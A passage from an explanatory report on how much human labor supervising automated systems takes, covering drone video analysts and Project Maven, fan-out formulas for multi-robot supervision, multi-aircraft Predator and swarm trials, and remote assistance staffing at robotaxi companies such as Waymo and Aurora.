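The Air Force assigned a fixed number of analysts to each patrol, as it did with pilots. Each Predator or Reaper had one narrow camera view, so every additional patrol meant one more screen to watch. Automating the flying wouldn't reduce this work, because the aircraft would still send back an hour of video for every hour it flew. If automation let it stay up longer, the analysts would have more video to watch.

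Cameras that cover a wider area add work even when the number of aircraft stays the same. Gorgon Stare, which the Air Force began fitting to Reapers in 2011, covers several square kilometers and can send analysts ten or more video windows. A planned successor called ARGUS could send 65. RAND calculated that if the Air Force assigned the standard 30 video analysts to each window, the about 3,900 windows expected by 2015 would need 117,000 people, equal to a third of the active-duty Air Force.

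RAND called this a fictitious "scare number" and pointed out that using the smallest permitted crews would cut it roughly in half. Others presented it less cautiously. Lieutenant General Larry James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, told a conference that a RAND study had found a need for more than 100,000 analysts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Let the Machine do It*. He said in the magazine's *Focusing ISR* that the service had roughly 6,000 across the network. The Defense Science Board warned that wide-area sensors would require up to 2,000 analysts per patrol, which looks like the same multiplication (65 windows times 30 people is 1,950). These figures show that the Air Force could not keep its staffing rule, but they don't predict how many analysts it would hire.

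One way to need fewer analysts is to have each one watch several screens, as security guards do. RAND reviewed British experiments from the early 1970s in which people watched staged prison footage for suspicious behavior. Observers caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 percent with four or nine, and 64 percent or less with 16. RAND concluded that the Air Force was right to keep one analyst on each screen when the video needed immediate attention.

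It suggested other ways to save labor. An analyst who could speak into a headset instead of typing might do two jobs, watching and reporting. The Air Force could also decide which video needed live viewing and record the rest for analysts to review later, mostly in fast-forward. That would save many hours, but analysts would find some events too late for anyone to respond.

### Whether analysts oversee the aircraft

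CSIS leaves analysts out of its count on the grounds that a crewed aircraft with the same camera would need just as many. That reasoning is sound for comparing the two kinds of aircraft hour for hour, but it works less well for total labor, because the drones flew many more hours. CSIS reports that U-2 spy planes kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year while the Global Hawk, which does similar work, grew to more than 32,000. By 2017 the Predator and Reaper fleet was flying about six times as many hours as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. CSIS attributes this to demand that crewed aircraft had been unable to meet, and adds that the drones' abilities created more demand. Many of the analysts' jobs therefore existed because drones made so much flying possible.

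Analysts arguably count as overseers because the crew of an armed aircraft relies on them to understand what it is looking at, and a mistake can kill someone. The contractor who spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compared the job to reporting a dangerous person to armed police, who arrive expecting a threat because they trust the report. Another analyst said that video analysts could tell the crew to abort a strike in some circumstances, which is checking in the ordinary sense.

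The check did not always operate, however. According to the contractor, analysts in one unit usually played a smaller role once a commander had authorized force. They also saw the video slightly later than the crew did, so when events moved quickly the crew sometimes stopped consulting them.

Screeners who do their job properly may still have no direct way to correct what troops on the ground hear, as a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, showed. US aircraft attacked a convoy of trucks, killing up to 23 civilians and wounding 12. A Predator crew in Nevada had been following the convoy while screeners in Florida watched the video. The troops on the ground could talk to the Predator crew but not to the screeners. Military investigators blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and found no fault with the screeners, according to a Guardian timeline that New Age Islam reposted.

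Counting video analysts as overseers roughly doubles the oversight labor in a patrol. If analysts only serve the demand for intelligence, the overseers in RAND's list are the 13 pilots, 13 sensor operators and five mission coordinators, or 31 of 192 people. If analysts also oversee the aircraft, the 30 video analysts bring the total to 61. The 23 signals analysts could also count as overseers when they help identify a target. The 14 exploitation technicians do support labor on either view.

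Neither total is quite right, because the same analyst may record who visits a house over several weeks, which produces intelligence for a commander, and tell a crew that the object in a man's hands is a shovel, which is oversight. Staffing figures can't separate the two, and an analyst who spends days gathering intelligence may be there mainly in case the crew needs oversight. In both cases, though, the analyst is mostly checking what other people think they see, since a Reaper makes few decisions of its own. When software identifies the objects, the person who confirms or rejects its findings is checking a machine instead.

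### Project Maven

In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which became known as Project Maven, to develop such software. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the exploitation of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (Department of Defense, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, 2017). In his memo, Work listed a lighter burden on analysts and more usable intelligence among his goals, but he did not mention employing fewer analysts.

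The project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said that analysts were staring at screens for six to eleven hours at a time (AIwire, 2017). Hiring 1,000 more analysts was not realistic, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). The Pentagon therefore seems to have wanted the software mainly to cover video that it could not hire enough people to watch.

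The early software looked for 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense. The team had it working in the fight against the Islamic State before the end of the year, and the intelligence staff who used it praised it, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported.

Building the software also took new human labor. By December 2017 people had labeled 150,000 images by hand to train it, and the project expected to reach a million by January, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki. This was far less work than watching the footage. Even at five minutes per image, labeling a million images would take about 49 working years, while the Air Force's drone exploitation staff put in about 4,750 working years every year. But new sensors, terrain and kinds of targets would require more labeling.

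The Department of Defense budgeted $221 million for Maven in fiscal year 2020 and about $45 million a year after that. It does not appear to have published the number of analysts per patrol before and after it adopted the software, which would show whether Maven saved labor.

### Twenty people against two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Maven's use in a different job, choosing targets for artillery and other weapons. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had spent several years developing a version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the brief, the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members" and is widely considered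 the most efficient in US military history.

The software, called the Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites and other sensors and highlights possible targets. It then sends each proposed strike through the chain of command for approval and records the damage. Without it, staff move information between separate systems by hand, so the software could save a great deal of clerical work.

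A saving of 99 percent is harder to accept. Probasco doesn't say whether "performance" means targets per hour, time from detection to strike, or errors, and the brief gives no source for either staffing figure. Its evidence comes mainly from unattributed interviews and one exercise that the research team attended. Probasco explains that the system is in active use and that its details are not appropriate to publish. That constraint is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the comparison.

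The figure of 2,000 may describe far more than a targeting cell. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the US Air Force's statistical summary of the invasion, counts 1,966 people in the whole air operations center on March 21, 2003. The air campaign involved 41,404 sorties in 30 days, along with aerial refueling, airspace control, and search and rescue. Only 156 missions struck targets the Air Force classed as time-sensitive, and another 686 struck other mobile or important targets that came up at short notice, for a total of about 28 a day. If Probasco's figure refers to this center, the brief compares one team with a whole headquarters, most of which was doing other work.

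The figure of 20 leaves out many of the people who made the system work. Probasco describes how engineers from the companies that contributed to it, of which there were at least 21, worked beside the soldiers during exercises and deployments. The brief also doesn't specify whether 20 is the number on duty or the number employed. At a shift factor of five, keeping 20 seats filled all year would take about 100 people, though a unit at war could manage with fewer by canceling days off. Scarlet Dragon crews also fired at practice targets, while the 2003 staff fought a real enemy.

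The claim is therefore good evidence that software can shrink a targeting team, but not that one person can now do the work of a hundred. It is even weaker evidence about drone video, because Maven's leaders had shifted the project's focus and money from intelligence analysis to artillery, which caused friction with the intelligence staff who had expected the funding.

The remaining people still had to check the software. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off for that reason. They could do so only because they knew what a correct result looked like. Army leaders hope that units using the system will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

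### Staffing evidence up to 2026

The journalist Katrina Manson told Tech Policy Press in 2026 that every US combatant command now uses the Maven Smart System, including for operations against Iran. In April 2026 the Pentagon was turning it into a program of record, a status that normally brings steadier funding, according to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). These reports show that commanders want the system, but they don't give the number of people who work with it or check its output.

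The most detailed staffing figures for drone video still date from 2011 to 2015. At 84 people per patrol, the 56 combat lines that the Air Force said it could fill in 2026 would need about 4,700 exploitation staff, almost exactly as many as it had in 2011. The real number could be much lower if software now does part of the watching, or about the same if the Air Force has used the time saved to study more video.

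## How many machines one person can supervise

The Air Force assigned a pilot to every aircraft on patrol and an analyst to every live screen. One person can supervise more machines only if each can run for a while without help. Robotics researchers call the time a machine performs acceptably unattended its neglect time, and the time a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance its interaction time. These two times give a first estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise.

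### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help takes up 10 percent of someone's time. Ten such robots would take up all of it. Fan-out is therefore the length of the whole cycle divided by the part that needs a person:

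fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The "plus one" is the robot the person is helping while the others run. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its driver has a fan-out of about one.

Longer neglect times and shorter interaction times both raise fan-out. In the example, a robot that ran for 18 minutes instead of nine would raise it from 10 to 19, as would a control panel that cut the help to 30 seconds. But improving one time can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gained nothing. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it reaches the next obstacle later, but it gets less done.

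Neglect time also depends on the minimum performance considered acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's performance as a curve that falls with the time since someone last attended to it, and neglect time ends where the curve crosses a chosen minimum. A lower minimum gives a higher fan-out for the same robot and person. A claim that one person can supervise 20 machines therefore means little without the performance standard used.

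Both times are hard to measure. Researchers can put a robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. But in Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, people often stepped in before the robot got stuck because they saw it heading for a dead end. People who don't trust a robot also step in sooner. Interaction time is even harder to measure because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how many robots a person keeps active and use the formula to calculate interaction effort from that number. This method is useful for comparing two control panels, but it can't test the formula because it assumes the formula is right.

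The same reasoning applies to any other work a person might do while a robot runs. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats supervising more robots as one use of that free time.

### How waiting lowers the answer

The basic formula works only if the machines take turns. When two need help at once, one has to wait, and it may also wait because nobody has noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

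fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits an average of one minute for attention, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5.

The wait also grows with the number of machines, so using the formula requires assuming a number first. Suppose robots run for an average of nine minutes before needing help, help takes an average of one minute, both times vary randomly, and the supervisor notices every problem immediately. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average wait of about 21 seconds with four robots, for which the formula gives a limit of 7.6. With ten robots, the wait is about two minutes and the limit is four. The number of robots matches the limit at about six, so queues alone reduce the answer from ten to about six.

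Cummings and Mitchell measured waits in an experiment with twelve participants, nine of them military officers or cadets. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defenses. The aircraft flew themselves, and the participants changed the plans when targets or threats changed. Each participant used one of four scheduling aids, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

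Participants spent an average of 82 seconds on interaction. Aircraft waited 35 seconds in queues and another 264 seconds because the participant had not realized that they needed attention. Waiting took about 3.7 times as long as interaction. At that ratio, the robots in the example would have a fan-out of 2.9 instead of 10. In Cummings and Mitchell's own calculations for the busier sessions, waiting reduced the predicted number of aircraft by 36 percent with the most automated scheduling aid and by up to 67 percent with the others.

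More help from the computer did not always increase people's capacity. One aid highlighted periods when the participant was likely to be overloaded and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users weren't effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

Only three people tested each aid, so the differences between aids are uncertain. Because the simulation ran several times faster than real time, the waits in seconds don't apply to actual missions. The finding that unnoticed problems cause more delay than queues is more likely to hold elsewhere. Such problems accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

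### Why real limits are lower still

The formula has no separate term for the time spent switching attention. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to look through. Software can choose instead, but then the supervisor may not know why the robot needs help and may take longer to understand its situation. Olsen and Goodrich thought this catching up was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If catching up added 30 seconds to each one-minute interaction in the example, fan-out would drop from 10 to seven.

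None of these studies directly measured how long a person takes to understand a machine's problem after turning to it. Cummings and Mitchell's software recorded when a participant selected an aircraft, but it could not detect when the participant understood what was wrong. Cummings and Mitchell also considered only aircraft that operated independently. Machines that share a space or a task can get in each other's way, and one that stops may hold up several others, so each machine needs help more often as more are added.

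Requests also come in bursts. A storm or a failed radio network can stop every machine at once, and if ten robots each need a minute of help from the same person, the last one waits nine minutes. An operator that staffs for the average request rate will have too few people during a burst, but having enough for the worst hour means paying people to wait during the others.

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticize the standard fan-out formula for ignoring the time people spend on false alarms. If every real request came with one false alarm that took just as long to check, fan-out would fall by roughly half.

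Under the basic formula, the supervisor is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the ten robots to seven, before allowing for waiting or switching.

These conditions vary so much between tasks that experiments give very different limits. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled anywhere from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles.

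### One pilot for four Predators

The Air Force tried to raise the number of aircraft per pilot while its patrols were multiplying. Over four days in September 2005, a test unit used a system called multi-aircraft control to fly two Predators at once under one pilot, and then four, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The colonel whose wing tested the system called it a "quantum leap", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*.

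One pilot could control four Predators only when most of them had little to do. The pilot could attack a target with one while the other three circled near fixed targets. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator.

The new Predator control system became operational in March 2006 with a mission supporting the war in Iraq, according to *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006). That July, pilots were still learning to use it during combat missions. They had started with one or two aircraft and moved up to three, and the squadron expected them to reach four by January 2007. Its director of operations said the system allowed more flights per pilot and per ground control station, and that stations were also limited in number.

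Assigning one pilot to four aircraft reduced the total number of people needed by much less than three quarters. Four Predators would normally have had four pilots and four sensor operators on duty. The new system needed five people instead of eight, a cut of 38 percent. If each aircraft also kept its own mission intelligence coordinator, the number fell from 12 to nine, or 25 percent. The launch crews, maintainers and analysts still had the same number of aircraft to look after.

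Multi-aircraft control did not become standard practice. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, still described it as a future concept with a prototype control station. Ten years later, the Air Force still required one crew per aircraft, and CSIS urged it to let one operator control several where possible. The Air Force does not appear to have explained publicly when or why it moved away from multi-aircraft control.

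The prototype station had a second pilot's seat so that an on-call pilot could take over an aircraft in an emergency or when its mission became demanding. If that pilot had to stay at the station, four aircraft would need two pilots and four sensor operators, only two fewer people than before.

### A model of the pilot's workload

McGrogan and Schneider simulated the work of a Predator pilot controlling one to four aircraft. They took the pilot's tasks from existing descriptions of the job and checked them with pilots in the North Dakota Air National Guard. The Army Research Laboratory's modeling software scored each task by how much sight, hearing, thought, speech and movement it required. When tasks overlapped, the software added points for the conflict between them, especially if they required the same sense.

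These conflicts can add more points than the tasks themselves. In one simulated moment, a pilot was flying one aircraft by hand over a fast-changing scene when three chat messages arrived. The tasks scored 33.6 points, and trying to read everything at once added 72.2, for a total of 105.8.

McGrogan and Schneider set 60 as the saturation threshold, the workload score above which a pilot's performance may suffer if the load continues. They simulated 12 hours of the kind of surveillance that pilots had said took all their attention. The score was below 58.3 for 90 percent of that time, and they rounded this to 60, a limit also used in other models of workstation operators.

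They then compared quiet shifts, in which every aircraft did routine surveillance, with shifts in which one aircraft had to follow a fast-changing situation for about half an hour.

| Aircraft per pilot | Time above threshold, quiet shift | Highest score, quiet shift | Time above threshold, shift with one event | Highest score, shift with one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33 | 2.6% | 107 |
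| 2 | 0% | 60 | 5.9% | 179 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 188 | 18.0% | 234 |
| 4 | 21.5% | 385 | 29.3% | 351 |

In a quiet shift, one or two aircraft put little strain on the pilot, who had nothing to do for nearly 35 percent of the time even with two. With four aircraft, routine tasks overlapped so often that the pilot's workload was above the threshold for more than a fifth of the shift. McGrogan and Schneider considered the workload unmanageable while one of the four aircraft had an event. If two aircraft had events at once, the workload was too high even for a pilot supervising only those two.

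The percentages for three and four aircraft understate the load during the mission itself because they include shift-change briefings, which are easy work. Pilots have to brief each other separately for each aircraft, and these briefings took up 40 percent of one simulated shift with four aircraft, compared with 20 percent with a single aircraft. Excluding the briefings, the time above the threshold in that four-aircraft shift was 36 percent.

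Other features of the model may make the load look heavier than it is. The simulated pilot carries out every task as soon as it arises, while a real pilot can leave a message unread for a minute, delay a routine turn or ask the sensor operator to do it. The pilots who advised McGrogan and Schneider said they already passed some communication to their crewmates during difficult missions. Delegating tasks would make three aircraft more manageable, but McGrogan and Schneider point out that it would turn the pilot into a supervisor of enlisted operators who do part of the flying without a pilot's training. Because the work would move to another crew member, the Air Force would still need someone for every aircraft.

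The exact percentages are also less reliable than the trend. Tasks occurred at random times in the simulation, so results varied between runs, which is why the highest score with four aircraft was lower in the shift with an event than in the quiet one. But the increase in quiet shifts, from 0 percent with two aircraft to 21.5 percent with four, is large, and it occurred because more aircraft create more chances for tasks to overlap.

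### Why each additional aircraft saves fewer pilots

In a separate simulation, McGrogan and Schneider estimated how many fewer pilots the Air Force would need if workload were no obstacle. Assigning two aircraft to each pilot reduced the number needed by 45 percent, three by 60 percent and four by 67 percent.

The added savings shrink mostly because of simple division. If each pilot could always fly two aircraft, the Air Force would need 50 percent fewer pilots. It would need 67 percent fewer with three aircraft per pilot and 75 percent fewer with four. Going from three aircraft to four therefore saves only about 8 percent of the original pilots, compared with 50 percent for going from one to two.

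The simulated savings are lower than these because an aircraft on a demanding mission needed its own pilot. All three results are close to what one would get if only 90 percent of the pilots' work could be shared. In that case, savings could not exceed 90 percent, no matter how many aircraft each pilot supervised.

Each combat line has ten pilots in the United States. Flying two aircraft per pilot would save 45 percent of them, leaving 5.5, and flying four would save 67 percent, leaving 3.3. Going from two aircraft to four would therefore save only about two more pilots per line, or roughly 1 percent of the 192 people in RAND's staffing list. Judging by the model, it would also leave a pilot overloaded for a fifth of a quiet shift. Two aircraft per pilot gets most of the saving at a much lower risk, but each line would still need its ten sensor operators, as well as its coordinators, analysts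 and maintainers.

A more recent test reduced the number of sensor operators as well. On December 6, 2023, one pilot and one sensor operator from an Air Force special operations wing in New Mexico controlled three Reapers, according to Roza (2024), in *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*. Three Reapers would normally need six people, so the test cut the crew by two-thirds, compared with 38 percent for the four-Predator system. One person can't steer three cameras by hand at once, so the saving presumably depends on automatic tracking or on scenes that don't need close attention. A single flight doesn't show that a crew could control three aircraft every day, or that it could do so if two of them had to follow moving targets.

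### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested far higher ratios of robots to people in a program called OFFSET. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the program's final exercise and concluded, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, that one person can. The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. A commander in a virtual reality headset sent small drones and wheeled robots to search buildings, find a wanted person and secure the area. Printed tags stood in for people, bombs and clues.

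Before each mission, the team wrote a plan that could set dozens of vehicles moving at once. During the mission, the commander could select a building and order a search, and software would choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The vehicles planned their own routes without the commander flying or driving them, and drones with low batteries returned by themselves. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander's job to that of a quarterback who chooses a play and makes small adjustments.

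Group commands explain much of the difference from the Predator. A commander who sends six groups on six searches has six searches to follow, even if each group has 15 vehicles. The fan-out formula then applies to groups rather than to individual vehicles. Adding a vehicle to a group requires almost no extra attention from the commander, as long as the software can assign it a job and handle its problems.

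The commander could also neglect individual vehicles because losing one mattered little. Most of the vehicle models cost between about $750 and $4,000, while a Predator system with four aircraft and a control station cost $20 million. A wheeled robot that finished its task waited in place for its next one. The standard of acceptable performance applied to the whole mission, so several vehicles could fail without anyone having to respond.

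Adams and colleagues fitted two commanders with sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and estimated their workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates were in the overload range, about half an hour in total. The share was 6.1 percent in one two-hour shift.

Adams and colleagues also put the overload threshold at 60, but their results are not comparable with McGrogan and Schneider's. The Predator scores had no fixed maximum and reached 385. Adams and colleagues rescaled theirs so that 100 matched the highest score in an earlier model of a person supervising a single simulated aircraft. A commander and a pilot who both scored 60 were therefore not necessarily under the same strain.

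Adams and colleagues also could not measure visual workload, a central part of the job, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. They used an average from the earlier model instead, but an average can't show the moments when a commander had too much to look at, which is when overload is most likely. The commanders' own workload ratings were generally lower than the estimates, which is some evidence against a large hidden overload. But both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so a newly trained soldier might find the work harder.

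In the main shifts with a single commander, 81 to 93 of the vehicles were real and another 30 to 125 were simulated. The largest deployment began with 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared it, and they used 110 of the 190 real and simulated vehicles available to them. A simulated drone takes about as much of the commander's attention as a real one, so it is reasonable to include it in a test of workload. It should not count in a comparison of total labor, because it needs no battery or launch crew.

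Commanders struggled most when they had to deal with vehicles individually. In one early shift, the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks, and a commander had to pick out only the simulated ones. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people nearby. The commander described feeling "red lined". When network trouble delayed position reports by at least half a minute, the same commander said, "We were flying blind." During the two-commander shift, the network failed several times, and the team had to restart it and the vehicles. Automation had kept the number of requests low, but the failures affected many vehicles at once.

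The swarm had one commander, but several other people did much of the supporting work. A colleague decided which plans and searches to order and told the commander over the radio. The researcher running the workload study passed messages between the commander and the rest of the team. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, and other people laid out the vehicles before each shift and replaced their batteries. When the exercise's rules disabled drones, someone had to walk through the launch area with a device that reactivated them.

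The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so keeping 50 drones in the air continuously would require 150 to 300 battery changes an hour. If each change took two minutes, that would be full-time work for five to ten people, not counting those needed to repair drones or watch for accidents. The exercise shows that one expert can command about a hundred vehicles, but Adams and colleagues don't give the size of the support crew, so it doesn't show how many people it takes to operate them.

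## Remote assistance for driverless cars

Someone has to deal with every driverless taxi that gets stuck, because it has passengers inside and traffic behind it. This differs from commanding a hundred small robots, where the commander can carry on after several fail. Robotaxi companies rely mainly on remote assistance, in which the car drives itself and a distant person answers its occasional requests for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the work of dispatchers who advise human truckers.

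Aurora was answering Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox also replied. Their letters describe the job in some detail but omit most of the numbers.

### One request for help

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, gave the fullest description of remote assistance in its letter to Markey. Suppose traffic cones and a parked truck are blocking the lane ahead of one of its cars. The software can send a question to a remote assistance center even when it could confidently proceed alone. Waymo's system routes the question to an available agent who has passed a certification test for that kind of request. The agent reviews the situation and replies, perhaps by suggesting a path around the truck. This takes seconds on average, and the car keeps making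 its own driving decisions in the meantime.

The software then checks the suggestion against current conditions and can follow it, delay it or reject it. In one example Waymo published, the car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests for remote assistance before an agent answers. Other requests are trivial, such as checking whether the car is clean or whether someone is still inside. Collisions and other emergencies go to a senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, whose members talk to riders and the police and arrange towing.

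### Advising, watching and driving

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, so Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow each flight from start to finish. Pooling agents saves a lot of labor. Even with one person assigned to every four moving cars, Waymo would need several times as many people on duty as it has. At that ratio, observers in RAND's British examples missed about one incident in six.

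Pooling remote agents across cars saves labor but has two drawbacks. An agent who joins in the middle of a problem first has to work out what is happening. Pooled agents also see only what the cars report, so if the software misreads a scene with high confidence, the car drives on without requesting help, and nobody is watching who could stop it.

Remote driving requires much more of a person's time, since one driver can steer only one car at a time. Of the seven companies, only Tesla described allowing it in traffic, and Tesla called it a last resort in its letter. An operator can take control only when the car's speed is 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Otherwise Tesla's operators work much like Waymo's, taking requests from a queue and connecting only to the cars the software assigns them. They can also make a car creep forward or backward, change its destination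 or restart its computer.

The speed limit makes sense given the delay in the connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about four and a half feet at 10 mph and 20 feet at 45 mph. Delay matters less for advice, because the car can ignore an outdated suggestion. Markey's office doubts that cars always do so, citing a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

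Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a field worker or a firefighter to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for cars stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. It lets an agent prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

### Waymo's ratios

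In February 2026 Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time, including the Event Response Team. Each week the vehicles drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides. About half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest worked in the Philippines.

These figures give an on-duty ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo has not published the number of agents it employs, but with a shift factor of five, keeping 70 seats filled at all hours would take 350 people, for a payroll ratio of 8.6 vehicles per agent. If everyone worked 40 hours a week and never took leave, 294 people would be enough, and the ratio would be about ten.

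Not all 3,000 vehicles are driving at once. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 to 20 mph, including stops at lights, between 1,200 and 1,600 of them are driving at a typical moment. That is 17 to 23 cars per agent, about half the ratio for the whole fleet. Parked cars seldom need directions, though they still add to the cost of running the fleet.

Labor per ride is a better measure for comparing services of different sizes. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or 1.8 minutes per ride and 10.6 seconds per mile. This time includes waiting for requests, breaks at the desk and the simple checks, so the time agents spend helping a car on a typical ride must be shorter.

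The same figures imply a limit on how often agents can help. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents worked without pause, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles. If they were busy half the time, they could answer one every 5.7 miles. The true rate could be far lower. The number of requests the cars make could exceed this limit, because the cars resolve most of them without an agent.

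### The missing request rate

Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles and how often that help changes what the vehicle does. According to Markey's office, all seven refused to disclose how often staff help. Waymo called its request rate and its operator-to-vehicle ratio confidential business information, although its published numbers allow a rough estimate of the ratio.

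Waymo also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most of them themselves. That is a good reason to instead publish the number of requests that agents answer. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, objected that companies count these events differently, so readers could draw false comparisons. A regulator could solve this problem by defining which events to count.

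Motional gave the most detail about trends. In 2022 about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 percent because its cars had become better at changing lanes and going around them. The company did not give the total number of interactions, so the drop doesn't show how much less its staff help overall. Waymo reported that requests per mile had fallen "materially" and that it expected them to keep falling.

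After publishing the findings, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and began working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### Depots, roadsides and phone lines

Remote agents are "a relatively small portion" of the staff who support the fleet, according to Waymo's letter. The company also listed mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, workers who prepare the cars for passengers, security guards, depot managers and professional drivers who test the software. Separate teams answer riders' questions, take calls from the police and fire departments and manage major incidents around the clock. When a car can't continue, someone may have to drive it away in person or tow it.

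Most of this is support labor, and much of it resembles work that human taxi drivers do between fares, such as cleaning the car, charging it and noticing strange noises. Without a driver, the company has to pay somebody else to do these things. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes this as spreading the work across other roles.

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise had by then stopped its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and General Motors later closed the business. Cruise was a young company expanding fast, so its ratio is not good evidence of what robotaxis typically require.

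Cruise's figures also show how two accurate ratios can give opposite impressions. The company had more workers than cars, but it told CNBC in the same week that it had about one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. Assistants with 15 to 20 cars each would therefore have been busy for 30 to 80 percent of their time on duty.

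At Cruise's rate of 1.5 workers per vehicle, Waymo would have employed 4,500 people to run its fleet in February 2026, and its estimated 350 remote agents would have been 8 percent of them. Waymo probably needs fewer workers per car because it is larger and has had more time to organize its depots. But even at half of Cruise's rate, remote agents would have made up only about 16 percent of the staff.

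### Driverless trucks and small fleets

Aurora's specialists can't drive its trucks remotely. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe maneuver on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Specialists therefore don't have to answer instantly, but someone may still have to go to a loaded truck on the shoulder before it can leave.

Aurora doesn't publish its ratio, but its shift schedule can be used to calculate the minimum staff for round-the-clock coverage. Specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, for an average of 42 hours. A week has 168 hours, so it takes four people to fill one seat, before allowing for vacations or sick days. With the same shifts, even a company with only ten trucks would have to employ at least four specialists, however rarely the trucks needed help.

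Breaks increase the number of staff needed when someone must always be available. May Mobility gives its agents ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, for a total of 80 minutes in a workday of 8.25 hours. Covering those breaks takes 19 percent more staff. The company doesn't need a night shift because its agents work only between 7:45 a.m. and 6 p.m.

### Why large pools need less slack

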